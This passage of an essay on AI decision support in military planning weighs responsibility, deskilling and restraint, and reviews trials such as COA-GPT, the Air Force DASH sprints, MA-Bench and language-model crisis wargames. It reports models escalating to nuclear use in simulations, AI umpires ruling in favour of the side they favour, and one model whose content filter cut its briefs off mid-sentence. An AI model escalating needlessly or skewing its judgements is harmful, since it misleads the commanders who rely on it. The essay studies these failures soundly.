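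The companies need this understanding as well. Western armies generally favour mission command, in which commanders say what they want achieved and leave much of the method to their subordinates. According to Army doctrine quoted in an article published by the U.S. Army War College, this requires "mutual trust and shared understanding". In *Transcending weapon systems*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Klaus writes that decision-support systems could push armies away from mission command. He fears that soldiers will receive detailed instructions about routes and targets on a screen and follow them without question, even when they have information the system lacks.

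Polished drafts add to the problem. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, warns that AI tools produce plausible plans that hide where someone still has to use judgement and set priorities. A half-finished whiteboard sketch has visible gaps, but when a fluent order promises the same guns to the road and to the ford, readers may not notice that someone still has to choose between them.

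These arguments are persuasive, but they show only that a staff needs to work through its plan, and writing the plan is just one way to do that. Battalions routinely carry out plans that brigade staffs devised, and they come to understand those plans through briefings, their own planning and rehearsals. Officers who spend an hour trying to defeat a machine's draft probably learn more about the plan than officers who write their own and then say "no change" through a midnight wargame. The tool can also list the crossing points it rejected. Still, a battalion that is puzzled by its orders can ask the brigade, and if the brigade staff never worked through the machine's plan, no one in the chain of command can answer.

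Staffs can also think a plan through themselves and have AI write it up. Officers of a U.S. airborne brigade describe doing this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They talked through their plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed them, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The officers still understood their plan, but they may have lost a little by not writing the order themselves, because an officer sometimes notices a fuel shortage only while writing the fuel annex.

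### Who is to blame

Klaus thinks commanders who leave more of the mental work to software may become less able to take full moral responsibility for their decisions. Simpson has developed the most precise version of this idea, but he still wants commanders to follow the better plan.

Simpson asks the reader to imagine a sailor who must hold down a button while a ship's defensive gun engages 1,000 targets in five seconds. She formally approves every shot but cannot judge any of them. He argues that blaming her for a mistake would be exploitative, because it would let the armed force escape blame for the situation it had put her in.

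Simpson thinks unpredictable brilliance puts a commander in a similar position, even if she has hours to think. A surprising plan contradicts the principles she would normally use to assess it, so she can rely only on the tool's general reliability, which was mainly for the people who tested and approved it to establish. If she uses the tool as they directed and the plan fails, whoever authorised the system and regulates its use is chiefly responsible. No one may be to blame if the expected good was large enough to justify the risk. Simpson then extends the argument to unsurprising plans. He says that once an army has authorised the tool, commanders can no longer be blamed or praised for following it, and he expects a "post-heroic era" in which only the lowest tactical levels still need leadership.

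An opponent of AI help can accept nearly all of this and treat it as a reason to refuse. The soldiers at the river are owed a decision by someone who looked at this river and this enemy and will answer for sending them across, but an office that approved software three years earlier never considered those soldiers.

Filler denies that the blame moves at all. A ship's captain answers for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep, because her job includes building a crew that acts responsibly without her. He compares a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it to one who orders fire based on an unverified report. He borrows the political theorist Toni Erskine's distinction between delegation, in which commanders hand over a task but keep the judgement, and abdication, in which they treat the machine's output as settled.

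Filler also thinks AI could make it easier to hold commanders to account. People who decide under stress are opaque too, because fear, fatigue and faulty memory shape what they do. Software can keep a detailed record of the information it used and the options it ruled out. After a failed crossing, an inquiry might learn that a report of flooding reached the system at 21:10, that the tool then recommended the road, and that the staff dropped the road plan at 22:40. Without that record, the inquiry would depend on what tired officers remembered. Filler adds that a log is only evidence and that a person still has to answer for what it shows.

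Such logs do not show whether the commander read the warning or merely clicked past it, and the reasons a language model gives for a plan may not be what produced it. But Filler's argument still weakens the extension of Simpson's argument to ordinary plans. If a commander could have checked the ford against a patrol report and didn't, an authorisation from headquarters is a poor excuse. Simpson's argument is much stronger when nobody on the staff can assess the plan. In that case, Filler would blame the commander for using a system she did not understand, while Simpson would blame those who gave it to her.

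Someone usually has to answer for the plan on either view, so responsibility is a weaker reason to refuse than it first appears. A commander who turned down a safer AI plan because she wanted the plan to be her own would also struggle to justify that to the soldiers who carried hers out. She has a better reason to refuse if the army gives her an AI plan too late to check and still expects her to sign it.

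### When force becomes easy to plan

Planning an attack by hand takes time and effort, and the people doing it have to think about whom it will kill. Filler believes the unease this causes has helped to restrain violence. He says AI could be a "moral car wash", in which layers of calculations and confidence scores let leaders feel that the killing was authorised by a procedure rather than by them.

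He is most concerned about governments using AI to decide whether to fight. Software that predicts an enemy's intentions can reduce several possible futures to one number. A leader who reads that an attack is 85 per cent likely may feel compelled to strike first, whereas uncertainty has often made leaders hesitate. The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the U.S. National Defense University warns that if a system uses its own earlier outputs as input, commanders may judge an operation by how coherent the model's account of it is, and gain an illusion of precision and control.

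Klaus expects the fastest possible pace to become normal inside a headquarters. Officers who slow things down to check a result may then face peer pressure or bullying. He also objects to software that calculates how many people a plan will kill, since soldiers expect a human commander to weigh their lives. He acknowledges that armies already use simple computer tools to estimate harm to civilians.

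At its strongest, the argument is that a government which needs a month to prepare a raid has a month in which somebody may talk it out of the idea. If AI cuts the month to a day, that chance largely disappears. (Whether language models themselves tend to escalate is a different question, which simulated wargames can test.)

But slow planning is a crude way to restrain war. It delays the evacuation of a town as much as a raid on one, and a government with enough staff can prepare plans for many raids in advance. Fast planning might even prevent an attack, if a minister saw it fail in most of twenty simulations. At the bridge, others have already decided to fight, so slow planning there mostly shifts danger from one group of people to another.

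Software could also restrain soldiers. In 2005, U.S. Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians at Haditha in Iraq. Two researchers who studied one minute of the incident found that the marines had missed several visual cues, including a car that rode too high to be full of explosives. French and Lindsay imagine a system that would have pointed out such cues and calmly repeated the rules on opening fire. Nobody knows whether angry men would have listened. Filler proposes creating friction deliberately, through rigorous testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do. That seems better than relying on staff officers' exhaustion to slow decisions, because a government can choose which ones to slow.

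### Why a staff is different from a machine

The commander in the bridge example chose between two plans that her staff had prepared, so she did not devise the plan herself either. If a commander who relies on staff officers still exercises judgement and bears responsibility, it is unclear why one who relies on software would not. Opponents of AI help need to identify a morally relevant difference between the two kinds of reliance.

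Answerability is one possible reason to refuse AI help. An officer who invents a river depth can lose her post, and that risk makes officers careful. An officer can also refuse to draft a plan that shells a clinic. Punishing software would achieve nothing, and French and Lindsay point out that people would feel safer only once someone had found and corrected the fault. Yet an army can keep officers answerable by making each one sign for whatever the tool produces in her field, much as an artillery officer is responsible for firing data that a computer has calculated. This works if she has time to check the output before she signs, but otherwise she is in the same position as Simpson's sailor with the button.

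Shared danger is a less convincing reason to refuse AI help. Soldiers may find it easier to accept a risky plan from people within range of the same guns. But a division's planners may be far from the fighting, and staffs sometimes plan operations from another continent without anyone thinking that makes their work illegitimate. Danger can also distort judgement. Simpson notes that software has neither the ordinary soldier's fear of death nor the appetite for risk found in elite units.

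Whether a tool can explain its advice matters more. A commander can ask her operations officer why he prefers the ford and press him when the answer is vague, and after a year together she knows how far to trust his confidence. Language models answer questions too, and Filler is right that human reasoning is partly hidden, since people often make up their reasons afterwards. The useful test is whether the answer contains details the staff can check, such as a depth, a range or a route. A tool that passes this test is fairly similar to a staff officer in this respect, unlike one that only recommends sending a tank into the town.

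The most defensible difference between delegating to staff and delegating to software is that staff learn from the work. A major who develops courses of action for a commander may command a brigade ten years later, and loses that training if software does the work instead. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that compared a staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents. Whichever team did better, an army that adopted the smaller team would have twelve fewer officers practising planning.

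However, learning mostly benefits people other than those at the river tonight, who would be accepting a worse plan so that officers could get better at leading others. Hospitals ask something similar of patients when trainee surgeons operate, but they supervise the trainees and don't give them the most dangerous cases for practice. Armies have exercises, where a bad plan leads to nothing worse than embarrassment. The need to learn is therefore a strong reason to switch the tool off in training but a weak one before a real crossing. This is less clear in a long war, when experienced staff officers die or move on, exercises are short, and real operations may be the only remaining way to learn.

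### How much to refuse

The argument from practice supports regular periods without AI, but none of these arguments justifies refusing it at every step. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to train both with and without AI, partly because they will sometimes have to plan when it is unavailable. They add that someone who routinely ignores tools that could improve decisions may lack the virtue of prudence. French and Lindsay cite the U.S. Naval Academy, which dropped its courses on navigating by the stars and then restored them. The navy still used GPS, but the courses would give officers a substitute and let them notice when it was wrong.

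Vallor suggests automating only tasks where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and otherwise using AI to give soldiers more information about what matters morally on the battlefield. Planners could use AI on either basis to search 200 pages of annexes for a clinic at 22:00, but not to decide which company takes the greater risk.

The need to understand the plan gives a staff reason to keep the tool out of course of action development until the officers have sketched their own options, and to play the wargame in person even if a model plays the enemy. The concern about responsibility is a reason to reject any recommendation that no one has been able to check. The concern about restraint applies mainly to governments and senior headquarters, which could refuse to let a prediction trigger a first strike. It gives a brigade staff little reason to refuse AI help.

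French and Lindsay propose one rule for all military decisions: AI should generate options and never choose between them. It must never present just one option, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority". They think several options would help officers who, under stress, believe they have only two choices. The rule keeps approval with a person, and it is easy to state and check.

Requiring AI tools to offer a minimum number of options fits badly with the proponents' own worry about deskilling. Staffs generate options during course of action development, and much of their learning and understanding comes from that work. A commander who picks from a machine's list still makes the choice, but her staff loses the work that would have taught them to judge the list. A minimum number of options also doesn't guarantee a real choice, because software could pad its list with weak plans,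 as staffs under pressure are tempted to do. When time is shortest, commanders often ask for a single course of action. The rule would then either forbid the tool's help or add plans that the staff has no time to wargame.

A staff could answer the first of these objections by sketching two plans of its own before asking the tool for others. The officers would get their practice and be less likely to anchor on the tool's first idea. But the sketches would take much of the eighty-five minutes the bridge brigade has for this step, and a staff with only three hours for the whole plan might not have time for them.

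## Trials that compared AI plans with human plans

How much a staff loses by keeping a tool out of course of action development depends on whether the tool plans better than the staff does. Few trials have compared the two directly. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) reports an early one, which tested a planning tool for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A task force had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The tool wrote a plan within seconds, and its best version scored on average 3.4 per cent less than one human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

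The trial used a crude score that added ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge, and subtracted ten for each friendly unit destroyed. A plan could therefore make up for a lost unit by getting one more across. The tool's plans lost more friendly units than the expert did, perhaps because the tool gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert steered the units with a mouse throughout. The enemy units held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol and did not try to outwit their opponent.

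### Eight seconds against sixteen minutes

The U.S. Air Force has since run a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, programmers from several companies and the Air Force spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools, which military personnel try out in simulated battles.

The DASH trials cover battle management, which is narrower and faster than the bridge brigade's planning. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions in four groups, with battle planning and battle management in separate groups, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Battle management consists of the 13 decisions that people directing forces make during an operation. The results therefore apply more to the ten minutes after the lead company finds the ford too deep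 than to the seven hours of planning the night before.

The Air Force's DASH-1 trial, in April 2025, covered working out what can be done about a given object, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools. The official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that they decided seven times faster with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors about as often. Because the battle managers always used the tools second, practice may explain part of the gain. The Air Force could have ruled this out by having half of them start with the tools.

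DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. The best-known figures came from Major General Robert Claude (no connection with the language model), the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the AI tools produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. That is a 400-fold difference in time per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, described a sixteen-fold gain in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two officers may have timed different parts of the work, such as the software's calculation alone and the whole process until a person chose a plan.

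Some of the machine plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. The sensor has to detect the target's heat, which cloud can block. Because the weapon and the target are both real, only someone who knows the weapon and has checked the weather will see the problem. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left the programmers too little time to build in every relevant factor.

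However, in the official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley writes that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, because software that errs as often as people do will still produce more bad plans if it produces far more plans. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, 300 solutions would include about 90 bad ones, while a human team that erred equally often would produce about one bad plan in its three. Claude was concerned about the person who has to find the errors, and the release's accuracy comparison doesn't measure that person's work.

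The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read all 300. But a tool that doesn't account for cloud may well rank the infrared weapon first. Henley also projects that one change to the algorithm would have raised the weaker tool from 70 per cent to over 90, though the programmers would have needed another run to confirm this.

### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

The most striking result came from DASH-3 in September 2025, in which American, Canadian and British personnel had to devise whole courses of action, for instance to plan an airstrike, redirect aircraft whose base had been damaged or protect a disabled, drifting ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent. The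 corresponding flaw rates, 52 and 3 per cent, are the same as in the earlier example of the exhausted staff with an excellent tool.

Ohlund himself warned against reading too much into the comparison. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, he explains that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how well each missile and jammer works, and then had an hour to solve problems under deliberate pressure. Unlike the software, people forgot or misremembered what they had read.

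This makes 48 per cent a poor estimate of what a trained crew does with its own weapons, but it may be a fair estimate of what junior people do when they face unfamiliar problems with little time, as happens in war. Supporters of AI help say staffs need it most in those conditions.

The data preparation is a harder objection to dismiss. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing package in advance, making the data consistent, adjusting the spreadsheets and converting the text into a form its software could use. Part of the 97 per cent is therefore due to the people who did that work. The bridge brigade gets the division's order at 18:00 in whatever state the division sends it. A fairer trial would have given the human crews the cleaned-up package too, or counted the hours the company spent on it.

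The Air Force also published a score for only the best of the six companies' tools, which slightly overstates that tool's accuracy. If all six tools were right 90 per cent of the time and assessors scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one tool reached 97 per cent by luck. Such luck cannot explain a gap of 49 points, but a unit that received one of the other five tools could not count on 97 per cent.

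Weather, which had spoiled some of the DASH-2 plans, played a smaller part than it would in a real operation because the simulation could not fully represent it. Organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves instead. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was only one of the 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

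The figures also compare people with software, although the Air Force says it wants the two to work together. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Henley gives no score for plans people made with a tool's help. So DASH-3 gives estimates of how often people and software produce flawed plans, but not of how often people catch the software's flaws or reject its sound plans.

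### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, which linked the tasks of the first three DASH trials into one chain. One tool proposed what to do about a target, another chose the weapon, and a third built the course of action around it. A chain like this can be wrong more often than any one of its tools. Suppose the tools' errors are independent and nobody catches them. If each tool is right 97 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, the chain is right about 34 per cent of the time.

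The Air Force has not published figures showing whether this happened. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends again showed much faster decisions. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes an air battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six with the tool. The personnel also acted as expert evaluators, looking for faults in the software's logic while its developers sat behind them. That is a sensible way to improve the tool, but after two weeks of helping to build it, the personnel were not the best judges of whether it works.

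Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's report on it, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for the quality of the plans. The rules of engagement changed partway through the scenario, and Ohlund says the experimenters are moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to the choice between the road and the ford, but they are harder to score because competent assessors may disagree about which answers are valid.

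### Two students and fourteen

The trial closest to the bridge brigade's work took place at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College. It covered mission analysis, the second of the Army's seven planning steps. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Skyler Kepley, a student, describe it in Small Wars Journal. Fourteen students did the analysis as usual, with minimal AI support. Two others built AI agents, which are language models each given instructions and documents for one job. One agent listed tasks, constraints and risks, one analyzed the enemy and the ground, one combined the results into a mission statement, and one turned everything into a briefing.

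The fourteen took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours. The two took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. Weist and Kepley rated the AI team's briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the staff's, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on visuals. They found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. The agents could describe the terrain but not draw it, and the intelligence part of their briefing scored only 30 per cent. Some risk assessments were missing because nobody had told the agents to write them.

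Each side had only one team, so a better group of fourteen or a weaker pair could have changed the result. The time comparison is also slightly unfair because the staff's total included half an hour of rehearsing the briefing. Leaving out the visual slides removes something a commander needs. At the bridge, an officer would notice from a map of the riverbank that trucks cannot leave the ford.

The scoring standard is a bigger problem. Full equivalence meant an exact match with the student staff's product, so the agents could lose marks by improving on it and gain them by repeating its mistakes. If a perfect analysis makes 100 points and the students made 60 of them, an AI briefing that matched 90 per cent of their work would make 54.

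*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measures language models' mission analysis against an independent standard. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company behind Hermes. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. They also listed 1,257 specific things that a good analysis should do or avoid. For each crisis, twenty language models each wrote several briefs of up to 3,000 words. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the listed items right.

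The models included 58 per cent of the points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those they had to infer. At least six in ten of the failures were omissions. The models handled constraints well but often left out the decisions a commander would face later and the information needed to make them. A brief for the bridge might describe the ford correctly but not say that a patrol must report its depth by noon to give the commander time to switch to the road. Officers checking such a brief might miss the omission because every sentence in it would be correct. The models also made about four outright mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

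Claude Fable 5.1 failed in another way. Its maker's content filter cut off nine of its briefs in mid-sentence, including every brief it wrote on one of the crises. If a military staff relied on this model, the supplier could refuse to help halfway through a document.

None of this shows that staffs do better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. A tired brigade staff with two hours might score well below 62 per cent. The college's trial compared AI with people but lacked an independent standard like the one in MA-Bench. Giving the MA-Bench documents to several staffs, some working with AI and some without, would supply the missing comparison.

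### Who decides that a plan is good

| Trial | AI used | Who judged the result | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 Vision | The game's scoring system | Bridges crossed, units destroyed and lost |
| DASH-1 to DASH-3 | Undisclosed tools from unnamed companies and the Air Force | The Air Force | "Valid" or "viable", without published criteria |
| Staff college | Agents of roughly GPT-4.1's ability | Apparently the experimenters | Match with the student staff's briefing |
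| MA-Bench | 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6, checked against four planners | 1,257 items written by experts |

The models in the COA-GPT and staff college trials are long out of date, and repeating those trials now would probably produce better plans. In MA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored clearly higher than the older GPT-5.4, and companies have released stronger models even since Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran their tests. Newer models could also close the gap in graphics, where the college's agents lost many marks.

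Experts often disagree about what counts as a good plan, and better models do not settle that. It therefore matters how a trial judged its plans, but the Air Force's releases on DASH-3 leave out the number of plans behind the percentages, the assessors' criteria and whether the assessors knew which plans came from software. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four qualified planners to answer the same 190 yes-or-no questions about AI-written briefs, and the planners split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Each question covered one narrow point, and judging whether a whole course of action is viable leaves more room for opinion.

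A viable plan can also be predictable, like the road plan at the bridge, which the enemy company has dug in to meet. Assessors who go by doctrine would reward a tool that always proposes the obvious attack, and they might reject the kind of surprising plan that Simpson expects from very capable software. COA-GPT was tested against a scripted opponent, which could not be surprised. The published results therefore provide little evidence about whether AI plans would beat an enemy who is trying to predict them.

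The published DASH scores also don't measure how well a plan fits the commander's intent, although the DASH-2 tools used that intent to rank their suggestions. MA-Bench grades this, and the models met 66 per cent of the requirements on the higher headquarters' mission and intent. COA-GPT's score doesn't count civilian deaths, so a plan that shelled the clinic would lose no points. The Air Force has given no separate figure for civilian deaths in DASH, even though battle managers are supposed to consider the risk to civilians when they choose a weapon.

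*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI recommendations are lawful. The researchers built 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, disguised the countries and places, and had experts in military law mark the legal limits in each. Some scenarios involve human shields or a military target next to a protected building. The researchers score each recommendation's tactical quality and legality separately, because averaging the two could make a clever but unlawful plan look good.

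Li and colleagues tested nine models. The leading commercial ones mostly stayed within the law, but small models that can run on portable equipment had violation rates close to 70 per cent. Violations were less frequent when models had to write out their reasoning before recommending anything. The test used situations chosen for their legal difficulty, so these rates do not show how often an ordinary plan would be unlawful. Li and colleagues did not put the same dilemmas to officers, who might also do badly, especially late at night. The results matter most for a brigade that loses its network connection and must rely on whatever model fits on its own laptops.

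## Trials of AI as wargame player and umpire

When a staff wargames its plans, AI can take over playing the enemy, judging what each move achieves, recording the results and comparing the courses of action. At the bridge, the enemy player decides whether the reserve drives for the ford. The umpire decides whether the brigade's artillery stops it on the way. The recorder notes the result, which the staff later uses to compare the ford plan with the road plan.

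A mistake by the umpire affects everything that follows. If the umpire wrongly rules that the guns destroyed the reserve, the enemy player has nothing left to move, the recorder writes down a success, and the ford plan wins the comparison. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the umpire "the dominant player" for this reason.

### One turn at the staff college

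The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College ran an AI-assisted wargame on 12 November 2025. Two of its officers, Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, and four students describe the method in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal. Two groups of 16 students had spent three days planning a joint campaign in the Indo-Pacific. The college had given an AI agent the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of how likely missiles are to destroy their targets.

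At the start of each turn, the staff sections entered their units' tasks, purposes and locations in a spreadsheet version of the synchronisation matrix. They gave locations as squares on a lettered and numbered grid, because language models read maps badly. An operator sent these rows to the agent with a short instruction. The agent replied with 800 to 1,200 words on what had happened, including losses, new positions, fuel stocks and what the friendly side had learned about the enemy. The officers then huddled for 60 to 90 seconds, questioned the agent about anything that looked wrong, corrected it and entered their next moves.

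A turn took 15 to 25 minutes. At that pace the bridge brigade could play three to five turns in its hour and a quarter. Together the two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two each. If nine is the sum for both groups, each played four or five turns, and the gain was between twofold and fivefold. Williams and colleagues call it fivefold. In the sixth turn the agent pointed out a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students handling supply had missed.

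Williams and colleagues also claim that hundreds of probabilistic repetitions within each turn made nine turns equivalent to 900. These repetitions show how luck could change the result of one enemy decision, but not what would happen if the enemy made a different decision.

The agent made mistakes, several of which made the plan look better than it was. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and its estimates of losses were optimistic. It also lost track of the game when the conversation exceeded its memory, so the officers had to brief it again. Some earlier versions had shown a bias towards the friendly side that Williams and colleagues call "unacceptable".

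Thad Weist, who also ran the mission analysis trial, found the same bias in another wargame at the college, which he and two students describe in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*. When the staff described every friendly action in detail, the AI consistently ruled in the friendly side's favour. They then ran two agents side by side, and the one that received only the main effort and key tasks gave results they found more realistic. This bias makes it harder to compare courses of action fairly, because a staff that likes the ford plan will probably describe it more fully than the road plan, and it may win for that reason.

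In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI ruled that the battalion kept 75 per cent of its strength and the enemy only 40 per cent. The staff thought this unrealistically favourable. The AI explained that it had counted the full effect of aircraft and artillery, so the staff reran the turn with weaker support. The battalion's remaining strength fell to 65 per cent with weak artillery, 70 per cent with weak air support and 55 per cent with both.

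The reruns show that the ruling depended on air and artillery support, and that the staff had assumed this support would achieve little. Weist and his co-authors conclude that the reruns also proved the AI's logic sound. But the same AI produced every figure from the same tables, so the reruns cannot show that 75 per cent was right. A ruling by an experienced umpire who had not seen the AI's answer would have been an independent check.

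### How steady the umpire is

A staff can at least test whether an AI umpire gives the same ruling twice. Epstein took 378 moves from nine games with scripted players. For each move, the player stated the chance of success, the umpire turned it into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. He kept the die rolls fixed and had the AI rule again. Between 3 and 6 per cent of the outcomes flipped between success and failure when the AI could only adjust a number from the rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number freely.

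If the bridge wargame needed twenty rulings, an AI umpire left to its own judgment would reverse about three of them on a second try, and one of those might be whether the guns stop the reserve. Totals can hide differences in individual rulings. When a panel of four AI judges disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes, the number of successes changed by only eight because most of the differences cancelled out. Epstein measured whether rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct, and a rulebook can produce the same wrong ruling every time.

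NATO's experience also supports using firm rules. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the organisers' account of a trial in Norway, reports that a game played entirely by AI produced a coherent story but contained "critical procedural failures". The AI followed the rules much better once the organisers put them into a structured format.

### Language models in simulated crises

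Playing the enemy is harder to test than umpiring because there is no rulebook for what an enemy will do. Most research has had language models play governments during a crisis, where the main fear is that they will escalate.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models lead invented nations for 14 turns, while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. They scored each turn for escalation. In a neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26, while GPT-4's rose from about 5 to 11 and then fell to 6. All five models escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

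Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts to play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams facing the same choices. The models' responses broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. The simulated team discussions showed a "farcical harmony", with hardly any objections, although staffs run wargames partly so that officers will object to each other's ideas.

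The models in both studies are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that it did not have to honour. The results were alarming:

- At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.
- No model ever picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing.
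- GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

The deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation, to represent accidents, randomly replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one.

Later work suggests that much depends on how researchers build the game. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis, even after Red received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear war came only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and they admit they do not know which difference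 mattered. Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) instead attributes escalation to the training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, with about 380,000 answers from eight models. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and nuclear threats or use in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, although its predecessor had used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament. Those games included one against a copy of itself.

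Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent comes from how nuclear use was counted. Payne counted whole games, which had two players and averaged about 16 turns. If each player had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from the models, the scenarios, or escalation that builds from turn to turn.

Inconsistency is a problem here too. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Neither they nor Payne had human answers for comparison. So recent models still escalate in some games, but nobody has shown that they escalate more than people would in the same games. Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

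An AI enemy can also be too calm. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and military representatives. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, banned some oil exports and released staged footage, and the allies split over how to respond. But experts on Russia found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat and raised the pressure in steady steps, whereas they expected sudden, disproportionate moves. The organisers had included a penalty for escalation in its instructions but nothing about Putin's personality.

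A brigade faces a smaller version of this problem, without the nuclear options. A simulated enemy company that never retreats, as Payne's models never conceded, will make the crossing look bloodier than it is likely to be, while one that always reacts in measured steps will make it look safer.

### A thousand runs against the same enemy

The best argument for AI wargaming is that the games are easy to repeat. James Moorhouse, an Australia-based writer on wargaming, recommends in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that designers run a scenario thousands of times with AI, then have people play a few games on the branches that matter. A tired staff that plays one game tests its plan against only one enemy response, often the one it expected.

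Even a crude search for better enemy responses lowers the friendly side's win rate. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) used simple programs rather than language models to play 50 artificial scenarios. The friendly side won 92 per cent of them against a single enemy response but 82 per cent when the enemy side drew eight responses and used the best, so a staff that had seen only the first figure would have been overconfident.

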